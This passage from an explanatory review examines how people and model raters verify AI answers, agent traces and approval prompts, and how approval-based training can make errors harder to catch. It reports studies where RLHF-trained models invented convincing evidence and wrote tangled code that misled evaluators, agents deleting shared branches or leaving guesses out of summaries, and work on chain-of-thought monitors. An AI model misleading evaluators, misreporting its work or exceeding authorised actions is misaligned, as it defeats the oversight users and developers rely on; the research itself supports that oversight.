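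Nearly all the published scores come from three small language models acting as raters. To see whether these raters resemble people, Zhu and colleagues had 19 students judge 20 correct and 20 wrong answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time with only the answer and 80.9% with the justification as well. The difference is roughly four judgements out of about 150 in each condition, which could easily be chance, but the result gives no sign that the justifications helped.

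The model raters' accuracy rose from 55% with the answer alone to 85% with the justification. They also reached 85% without the justification if they could first write their own brief reasoning, so the justification seems to have replaced thinking the raters would otherwise have had to do. The students could do that thinking themselves, because they had passed a test on similar problems to get into the study. People with weaker maths might have gained more from the justification. In the conditions used for scoring, the models agreed with the students only moderately (Cohen's kappa was about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

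Zhu and colleagues also scored two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, before and after preference training. The method was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. For Tulu on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu's answers that were right | 66% | 82% |
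| Raters' accuracy on wrong answers they had accepted at first | 72% | 60% |
| Raters' accuracy on wrong answers they had rejected at first | 87% | 82% |
| Raters' accuracy on right answers they had rejected at first | 87% | 89% |
| Raters' accuracy on right answers they had accepted at first | 96% | 98% |
| Balanced score | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Zhu's team suggests that preference training makes all answers more fluent, which removes cues that would have revealed the wrong ones. Their full results, across two models and four sets of questions, look more like a general shift towards accepting answers. Accuracy in judging wrong answers fell in 14 of 16 cases, while accuracy in judging right answers rose in 14 of 16. The balanced score rose in six of the eight comparisons and fell only on GSM8K. The comparison is also imperfect because a better model gets different questions wrong, and those are probably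 harder to judge.

On GSM8K, the share of wrong answers fell from 34% to 18% after the training, while the raters' miss rates rose by a factor of about 1.4. Raters would therefore still miss fewer errors in total, unless the remaining errors were mostly of the harder kind.

The results for stronger models have a similar weakness. On GSM8K, raters who saw the justification caught 7% to 22% of the harder errors (those they had accepted at first) from the four most accurate models, and 47% to 60% from the other three. But a model that is right on 98% of 200 questions has only about four wrong answers, so a single mistake in the answer key would affect its result a lot. Strong models' errors are also not always hard to catch. Llama 4 Maverick got 90% of the competition maths problems right and had the highest balanced score of the seven models on them (0.83).

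### Rewriting the justification

If fluency hides errors, a different writing style might expose them. Zhu and colleagues had a model rewrite justifications as numbered steps, in formal prose, or more briefly, without changing the answer. On GSM8K, every style lowered the score for all three models tested, by up to 0.08. On the other question sets, scores changed only slightly, rising in some cases and falling in others.

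Two methods worked better. In the first, reflect-and-rephrase, a model compares an answer with several other attempts at the same question. It notes where they agree and differ, then rewrites the answer's justification to show which steps are doubtful. For example, if one attempt gives 12 apples and the others give 15, the rewritten version can mark the step where they diverge. This method raised the balanced score by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three models on both sets of maths problems.

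Reflect-and-rephrase did not work reliably on factual questions, and in the worst case it lowered the score by 0.07. Zhu's team thinks this is because inconsistent calculations reveal a mistake, whereas each factual claim has to be checked separately. A model that has learned a false date may also repeat it in every attempt, so comparing the attempts would not reveal the error.

The method for factual questions, called oracle-rephrase, splits the justification into separate claims, has a stronger model (Claude Sonnet 4.5) check each one, and inserts a visible note beside any claim that the stronger model judges false or can't verify. Scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09 for all three models on both sets of factual questions. For Llama 3.1's answers to MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, raters caught 29% of the harder errors with the original justification and 51% with the notes.

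Both methods succeed by adding information that the original justification lacked. The second is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone with a more knowledgeable model could ask it the question directly. The rater also partly follows the fact-checker's notes, and would presumably do so even when they are wrong. Zhu's team presents the methods as early demonstrations and did not test the rewritten versions in its study with students.

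### Passages, explanations and whole documents

In an experiment by Irons and colleagues, people checked answers using the full article, three retrieved paragraphs or an LLM's explanation. Those given the explanation caught 41% of the wrong answers, about half as many as those given the paragraphs, which contained no verdict.

The explanation may have done so badly partly because of how the researchers presented it. They prompted the LLM to justify each answer, right or wrong, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. Participants therefore had good reason to treat a one-sided argument as a second opinion. An LLM told to look for errors might have helped them more. The LLM sometimes wrote that the answer was wrong despite its prompt, and the researchers kept those explanations, which may account for part of the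 41%.

A simple search algorithm chose the paragraphs by how well their words matched the question and the AI's answer. If the AI wrongly said that a Scottish study took place in Alberta, no paragraph in the article would support that. People who saw the paragraphs accepted 65% of the answers, although 70% were right, so they were slightly too suspicious. Irons's team speculates that people rejected answers when the paragraphs didn't contain enough information to confirm them.

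How much this matters seems to depend on the type of answer. For simple facts, such as where a study took place, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. For answers that combined several points, such as the main finding or the threats to an animal, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than people with the paragraphs, but not significantly so after correction for multiple comparisons. A short extract can easily leave out a point that a summary should include.

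In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people had ten paragraphs to read for each claim, nearly 1,900 words in total. Reading them at ordinary speed would take about eight minutes, but people spent two and a half, so they must have skimmed. The paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for about 82% of the claims, so for the rest even a perfect reader would sometimes have had to guess. Retrieval tools that return less text save time but leave out more of the evidence, and the best amount probably varies with whether the answer depends on evidence from one sentence or many.

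### Citations and stated confidence

A citation can lead a checker to evidence the model didn't write, but only if they open it. The source may not exist, or may not support the claim. Si and colleagues showed people explanations that cited Wikipedia paragraphs, with the paragraphs displayed alongside. People relied less on wrong explanations than when they saw an explanation alone, but they were no more accurate than people who saw only the paragraphs. The experiment doesn't show the effect of citations alone, because the paragraphs were already on the screen.

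Citations might also make things worse if people take them as a sign of careful work and don't open them. Some participants seem to have done this with the Wikipedia quotes in ChatGPT's wrong explanations. A useful experiment would be to plant citations that don't support the claim, then count how many people open them and how many of those notice the mismatch.

A model's stated confidence helps a checker if it tends to be lower when the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them wrong, and expresses doubt about 300. If the doubt is unrelated to the errors, a checker who looks only at those 300 can expect to find at most 60 errors. If 140 of the wrong answers are among the 300, the same work could find more than twice as many.

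Experiments disagree about which of these cases is more realistic:

- In the study by Bansal and colleagues, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence did about as well as people who also saw an explanation.
- Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, found that people who read an LLM's ordinary explanations were worse at telling which answers were right than the model's internal confidence was. Choosing the type of explanation according to that internal confidence narrowed the gap for all three LLMs.
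- Zhu and colleagues ranked answers by three measures of the model's confidence and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. The balanced score typically rose by less than 0.02, and rewriting every answer this way worked about as well as picking the doubtful ones.

The last result came from LLM raters judging small models whose confidence often didn't indicate whether they were right, whereas Steyvers's team measured people's confidence. So hedging may well help when a model's least confident answers are wrong more often than the rest, which a developer can check before changing any wording.

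### Layout and highlighting

People may also miss an error because the text is tiring to follow. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 students solutions to school arithmetic problems in one of four layouts: ordinary text, text with the steps marked out, lines of simplified computer code, or a diagram linking the quantities. The last three layouts let students move through the solution at their own pace, put the question and a summary of its numbers beside the solution, and gave each quantity the same colour wherever it appeared.

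| Layout | Correct verdicts | Faulty step identified | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, better than any group. With only one correct solution per student, the study also provides little evidence about false alarms. The second column is better evidence because students had to identify which of several steps contained the error, which general suspicion wouldn't help them do. The differences in time between individual layouts were not statistically significant.

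The paper also reports the same overall test statistic for verdicts, faulty steps and time, which is probably a copying mistake. The separate comparisons with ordinary text differ from one another and favour all three interactive layouts on both verdicts and faulty steps, though the result for interactive text is close to the usual significance threshold.

These layouts helped people find errors without changing the reasoning, whereas the style changes that Zhu and colleagues tested had no consistent effect. This is probably because their raters were language models, which don't lose their place in a paragraph or have to look back at the question for a number. Results from model raters are therefore weak evidence about which layouts help people.

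The colours also had a different purpose from the highlights in the review experiments, which marked the words that had influenced the AI. The colours let a student see that the question had 20 tiles and the solution had 200. But Zhou and colleagues did not test the colours, the summary and the step controls separately, so nobody knows how much each contributed. In ordinary use the model would write both the summary and the solution, and if it misread the question, both might contain the same wrong number.

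### Evidence and fluency

These formats help a checker most when they would look different if the answer were wrong. In an invented example, 30% of answers are wrong, and a model can write a convincing explanation for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Reading a convincing explanation should lower a checker's estimate that the answer is wrong from 30% to about 27%. If a search instead finds a passage stating the same fact for 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, finding one should lower the estimate from 30% to about 5%. A checker who finds the explanation as reassuring as the passage will accept too many wrong answers that come with convincing explanations.

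A good layout makes existing evidence easier to use, but it doesn't add evidence in this sense. It can therefore help a checker find a mistake in an arithmetic solution, where the question and the working together contain everything needed. It can't do much to help a checker spot a made-up historical date, because nothing on the page conflicts with the date.

Evidence is also less useful if the model that made the error selects it. A model that has misread an article may quote the one sentence that seems to support its misreading. Even a simple search will favour passages that resemble the AI's answer if it uses that answer as the query. Checkers who can open the full document can look for evidence that was left out, though this takes longer.

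Developers can test a format by producing it for matched pairs of right and wrong answers, as Irons and colleagues did for all 15 of theirs, and counting the errors people catch and the correct answers they reject. Asking people which format they find most useful would be quicker, but in that experiment the LLM explanation got the highest average usefulness rating.

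## Checking the work of agents

An AI's answer and its explanation usually fit on one screen, but an AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and any of them can contain a mistake. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, describes five cooperating agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. To produce the names of two cities, the agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

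Early errors also affect later steps. If an agent opens last year's price list at step 3, it can do all its later sums correctly and still get the wrong total, and a checker who tests only the sums will miss the error.

Some actions can't be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent set out to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own computer. An agent's closing summary can also leave out choices like this, such as by giving a total price without mentioning that the agent guessed part of it.

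### Four ways to oversee an agent

People can approve an agent's plan before it starts, approve individual actions, watch it work, or review a record of its actions afterwards. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent uses a web browser for the user. The system offers all four kinds of oversight.

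| | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Approving the plan | Thinking the task through in advance | Choices the agent makes when something unexpected comes up |
| Approving each action | Constant interruptions | Effects the prompt doesn't show, and what several actions add up to |
| Watching live | Continuous attention | Anything too fast to follow, or that happens while the person looks away |
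| Reviewing afterwards | Reading a long trace | Harm that is already done, and anything the trace omits |

Users seem to take plans fairly seriously. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of requests to take a single action. Some of those rejections probably reflect a preference rather than an error the user found. A plan also can't cover decisions that depend on what the agent finds. For example, a user who approves "look up the ticket prices" hasn't approved the agent guessing a price it can't find. Users could give more detailed instructions, but Passi and Singh point out that spelling out every important detail defeats the purpose of delegating the task.

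Approving each action can stop harm before it happens, but it means that a user can't start a large task and walk away, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares designs for approval prompts and finds that plans and previews of file changes give the user the most information, while the most common kind of prompt, a single-line command, gives very little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and files, and user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative.

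Even a clear approval prompt may not be enough, because a person may need information that isn't part of the action being approved, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out. Suppose an agent reads a salary file, writes a summary and then asks to post it on the company's internal website. The post looks harmless to someone who has forgotten where the figures came from.

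Watching live works best when there is a quick sign that something is wrong. At a computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, agents analysed videos of walking fruit flies. A researcher checked a plot of the left and right legs. If the legs didn't move alternately, an earlier step had gone wrong. But the plot would still look plausible if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame. Watching may also make people less careful about approvals. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers, suggests that those who watch the agent and interrupt it when needed review its approval requests less closely.

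Reviewers who check an agent's work after it finishes can see the whole task, but they may be tempted to check only the result. In another task at the laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined the agent's steps. Such reviews seem to be uncommon, since *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that only 20% of developers logged or audited their agents' actions.

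### Redesigning the trace

Grunde-McLaughlin's team ran three rounds of tests to find a better way to show people what an agent did. Each round had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The original Magentic-UI display lists the plan, describes every action, summarises groups of actions and stores screenshots.

In the first round, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Person and agent together got 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations wrong. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent estimated a youth price it couldn't find, and three of the six participants noticed. Only two participants noticed that it had assumed the family lived outside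 Washington State, and one of them happened to be watching at the right moment.

Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some trusted it when it was wrong. One believed a log entry showing that the agent had added three items to the cart, although it had added two. Others changed their idea of what counted as correct as they went along. A participant who received five of the six relevant recipes decided this was probably good enough.

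For the second round, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand, each linked to highlighted screenshots:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions
- a short written account with phrases that opened the supporting evidence
- a specification, which listed what had to be true for the answer to be right and what the agent had assumed

Participants judged three finished tasks with each design. Two of the three answers were wrong. The published percentages imply these counts:

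| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Written account | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Each design came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. But participants' written comments give another reason to be wary of flowcharts. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the page. Participants liked the specification best on average, though some found it hard to match to the order of events and went back to the original trace.

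The third round tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking it took the participant to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with this interface and four with a copy of the original display. Half the outputs in each set were wrong. They could also use the web freely, and had a soft limit of five minutes per task. The following counts are again implied by the published averages:

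| | Original display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right outputs rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (1–7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when accepting a right output | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught errors about 15% faster with the new interface, but they didn't catch more of them. They also became more confident when they were wrong. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong output were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one. The new interface removed this difference, which an organisation could have used to decide which approvals needed a second look.

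These results are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero, and the interval for the rise in false confidence only just excludes it. The estimate for false confidence is based on 11 missed errors in each condition, and the calculation treats them as independent even though some came from the same person. Free use of the web may also have hidden a real difference in accuracy, because many participants did the task themselves.

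Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks in the interface contributed to the false confidence. They placed the ticks by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the trace falsely recorded as met still got a tick.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in an earlier count and 97% in the one it published in August 2026, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

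A high approval rate may mean that people have stopped reading the prompts, or that the agent rarely proposes anything bad. Suppose a user should refuse 10 of 1,000 prompts. A perfect checker would approve 99% of them, while someone who refused 30 at random would approve 97% and probably catch none of the 10. The approval rate therefore can't show how carefully people check unless someone also knows which prompts they should have refused.

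In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers each saw one approval prompt during a coding session whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An AI classifier that Anthropic built to replace these approvals blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers caught only six that it missed.

The experiment is good evidence that people can approve dangerous commands without much scrutiny, but the 13.6% refusal rate may not apply to ordinary users. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was making the classifier the default. Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused harmless prompts. If they did so 3% of the time, roughly as often as users refuse prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8, which would mean they were poor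 at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones as well as reluctant to refuse.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with habituation and with older research on long watches and rare targets. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the others, for instance by working faster.

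Evidence from real code reviews is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents in public software projects. Reviewers approved 28% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42% in the last tenth, while their average number of comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell.

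Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, though they can't rule out that the agents' code improved. The case for habituation seems weaker than they suggest, because better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments, and would leave approval of human-written code unchanged. They found that approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, but every reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two are hard to separate.

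The figures on interruptions are ambiguous too. Anthropic takes them as a sign that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That is plausible, since someone who approves every step has less need to interrupt. But users most often interrupted to give missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), so many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

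*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. Planted test prompts like Anthropic's could help a company tell which of these is the cause.

### Fewer and better prompts

If people stop reading approval prompts when there are too many, developers can save the prompts for actions that matter. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions through its API are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that estimate is right, a user who had to approve only irreversible actions would see about 8 prompts per 1,000 actions. However, an AI model classified the actions for this estimate. A reversible action can also do harm before anyone reverses it.

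*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for scientific computing whose agents can read logs and look things up without asking. Users must always confirm before an agent submits a workflow (a set of computing jobs), even if they have turned off confirmation for routine commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that confirmation prompts should also show whether an action can be undone. Automatic backups help too, because they let users undo a mistake they didn't notice in time.

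Anthropic has handed most of these decisions to the classifier. New Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have used it by default since 14 August 2026, and users take over if it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. In an earlier test, the classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and the company still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

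### A trace written for checking

Suppose a charity asks an agent to remove duplicates from its mailing list and email the spring appeal to everyone who gave money last year. After 64 steps, the agent reports that it removed 212 duplicates and emailed all 1,840 of last year's donors. A version written for checking might look like this:

| | What the checker reads | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Removed 212 duplicate entries (list attached) | 12–19 |
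| Claim | Sent the appeal to 1,840 addresses | 58 |
| Assumption | Entries with the same name and postcode are the same person | 12 |
| Assumption | "Last year" means January to December | 23 |
| Cannot be undone | 1,840 emails sent | 58 |
| Can be undone | 212 entries deleted, backup saved | 11, 19 |
| Unfinished | Could not open the file of donors who gave by post | 25 |
| Unfinished | 37 emails bounced, no second attempt | 60 |

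The word "all" in the original summary was wrong, because the agent never saw the postal donors. The new version also shows the checker where to look first. The rule for finding duplicates could have removed real donors, because a father and son with the same name may live at the same address. If 10% of the removals were mistakes, a checker who looked closely at 20 removals chosen at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake.

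Ordinary software can fill in some of this table from the log of the agent's actions, including which emails the agent sent and which entries it deleted. Software can't reliably list the assumptions, so a model would have to identify them, and readers couldn't tell from the page if it missed one. Some participants in the Microsoft study worried about this when they saw a short list of assumptions.

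The table has no green ticks, so the checker has to open the evidence to decide whether each claim is true. That might reduce false confidence, but nobody has tested this format. The interface that Grunde-McLaughlin's team built had many of the same features but didn't help people catch more errors.

### Who should carry the burden

Passi and Singh argue that individual users can't oversee agents alone. Their conditions for oversight, which overlap with those of Sterz and colleagues, are that users know the agent's limits, can see what it does, can control its behaviour and can step in before a failure does damage. They criticise developers for concentrating on the last condition. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done, and the market often rewards agents that finish their work without interruption. As a result, users can pause the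 agent but can't tell when they should, and they can become the scapegoats that Gaube and colleagues warn about.

They ask the companies that build agents to:

- let users click on part of a result to see the steps and reasoning behind it
- provide practical controls for limiting and guiding an agent before it starts, and explain when to use them
- select what to show according to the task and the user, so that an expert might get a detailed record and a novice a simpler summary with alerts

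They ask the organisations that deploy agents to:

- secure access to logs and the right to an independent assessment before they adopt a system, and define in advance what counts as an incident
- give the people responsible for oversight enough time, training and authority, including the power to stop an agent or demand that it redo the work
- set up reviews and audits at the level of teams and the whole organisation, as well as for individual users

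The fieldwork supports the claim that checking an agent can take a lot of expertise and time. Testing agents was the laboratory scientists' job, and they still nearly accepted the result based on a single fly. But the fieldwork did not measure how many errors users miss, or whether the recommendations would help. The first recommendation resembles the links in the Microsoft interface, which seem to have made checking faster but no more accurate. The evidence on workload gives more support to the recommendations to deployers, since a reviewer with no time to read a trace gains little from a better trace.

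Someone who runs an agent on their own laptop has no employer to provide time, training or a second reviewer. They depend almost entirely on what the agent's builder provides. Backups and safe default settings matter most for them because these still work when nobody reads the trace.

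## How training can make errors harder to see

The experiments described so far measured how well people find a model's errors, but training changes which errors the model makes. RLHF rewards whatever raters approve of, so it removes the mistakes they notice and leaves the rest, even if nobody wants the model to deceive anyone.

### Selection by approval

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, 30% contain an obvious mistake and 10% contain a subtle one. Raters approve 90% of the right answers and 20% of the obvious mistakes. They can't see the subtle mistakes, so they approve 90% of those too. In a simplified version of training, the developer keeps only the approved answers, trains the model to produce the same mix, and repeats.

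| | Right | Obvious mistake | Subtle mistake | Miss rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 38% | 15.0% |
| After one round | 78% | 9% | 13% | 62% | 13.5% |
| After two rounds | 84% | 2% | 14% | 81% | 13.0% |
| After many rounds | 86% | 0% | 14% | 90% | 12.9% |

The model makes far fewer mistakes, but raters now miss nearly all of those that remain. The number of undetected errors hardly changes.

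After n rounds, the share of each kind of answer is proportional to its original share times (approval rate)ⁿ, so the result depends heavily on whether raters approve subtle mistakes more often than right answers. Suppose they approve 95% of subtle mistakes but only 85% of right answers, perhaps because the right answers sound less certain. After ten rounds, about a third of all answers are wrong, almost all of them subtly, and undetected errors have risen from about 16% to 32%.

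This can happen even if the model has no aim to mislead and no internal sign that an answer is false. Real training can also teach a model to solve more problems or to make new kinds of mistake, but it still favours whatever raters approve.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect on real people. The study used two models that were small even for 2024, a version of Llama 2 for answering questions and DeepSeek-Coder for programming.

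In the question task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but the average one would take about 15 minutes to read. The 35 evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The researchers trained one version of the model with a reward model built from people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a general reward model built from chatbot users' preferences.

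For the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, people had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, as a simple proxy for human approval. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, about 34 on average.

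The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which, and earned more for correct verdicts. Training barely changed how often the model was right, but had a large effect on the evaluators:

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in outputs approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
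| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which problems it failed.

In programming, people became worse at telling right programs from wrong ones, not just readier to accept them. Wrong verdicts rose by 14.4 percentage points and approvals by 14.3, while the programs were correct about as often as before. Nearly all the extra wrong verdicts must therefore have been faulty programs that people accepted, and people can't have rejected many fewer correct ones. If they had only become readier to accept programs, they would have rejected fewer correct ones too.

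Evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, even though they worked about as hard. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the version, so a few gullible people don't explain the increase.

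The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. Before training, it sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its errors easier to notice. The trained programming model wrote fewer separate helper functions and more tangled code, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clearer structure made the fault easy to find.

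Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the faulty programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger, but on the RLHF-trained model the probe did little better than guessing. This fits the idea that selection can produce misleading outputs without any internal sign of deception, though one failed probe can't establish that.

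### A failed replication

The question task had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reran part of the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training program had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages. Because the model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward models could not check its answers, training could reward little except a convincing argument.

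Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but they used Llama 3.1, gave it whole passages, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's had stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from letting the model read the whole passage.

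They reran only one of the three versions and did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how often people would have accepted the corrected model's wrong answers. The programming task had a milder form of the same problem, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut short. The limit on program length may also have encouraged dense code. However, they write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result.

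In that version, the original team replies that many companies still cut text short in training, and that it withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, to imitate raters with no time to check a long text. The second point is partly reasonable, since hurried raters are common. But it doesn't justify withholding most of the passage from the model that has to answer, which a developer who wanted correct answers would avoid.

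The human results still show that training on approval can make wrong answers more convincing when the model can't produce right ones. They are poor evidence of how large the effect is in well-run training, and the human study doesn't seem to have been repeated on newer models. The critics don't dispute the general mechanism, and say that training on user feedback has already produced misleading behaviour in real products. Zhu and colleagues also found that preference training made wrong answers harder to flag, but their raters were language models.

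### The chain of thought as reading matter

If the final answer has become more convincing, a checker might look for problems in the chain of thought. But developers usually train reasoning models on whether the final answer is right, which rewards a chain of thought for helping the model reach that answer, not for being readable.

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate reasoning about the timing of events. Each person saw one of four kinds of text, including raw chains of thought from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and short summaries of them. On a five-point scale, people rated their understanding of the reasoning at 3.46 for the raw text and 4.55 for the summaries, and the mental demand at 4.65 for the raw text and 2.87 for the summaries. Yet the raw text was the most useful training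 data for three of the four smaller models tested, so the text that helps a model most can be the hardest for people to follow.

People gave these ratings without having to find an error. A summary can be easy to read because it leaves out the false start or doubtful step that a checker needs to see. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people looked for errors in reasoning chains, and missing steps were the hardest errors to detect. People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as they did when the reasoning was sound.

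Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reported that long, raw chains of thought overloaded them, and that they lost track of the reasoning when the model corrected itself or went back to an earlier idea. Some checked steps against the web or their own knowledge instead.

AI readers have different needs from human readers. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) cut off about 84,000 chains of thought at many points and gave each fragment to a small model. The chains came from 12 open models working on mathematics, science and logic. If the small model could then reach the right answer, the fragment had passed on useful reasoning.

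More accurate models tended to produce reasoning that was somewhat less useful to the small models (a correlation of −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked 11th of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first, so a model can be accurate and still produce useful reasoning. Because the study compared finished models that differ in many ways, it can't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference in usefulness.

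DeepSeek R1, whose text people found tiring, came third on this test. Length probably explains part of the contrast. The wordiest of the 12 models averaged 5,716 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, which would take a person nearly 20 minutes to read. The briefest averaged 686, which would take about two minutes. Reading more text doesn't tire a small model, and the repetition may even help it.

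### Measuring what a monitor can detect

Companies mostly use other AI models to read chains of thought, because there is far too much text for people to read. OpenAI's researchers use the term "monitorability" for how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model cheated on a test. Like checkability, monitorability depends on the reader as well as the text.

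Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested monitors in three ways:

- **Intervention.** They add something to the request, such as a hint, and measure whether it changes the model's answers. The monitor has to detect that influence.
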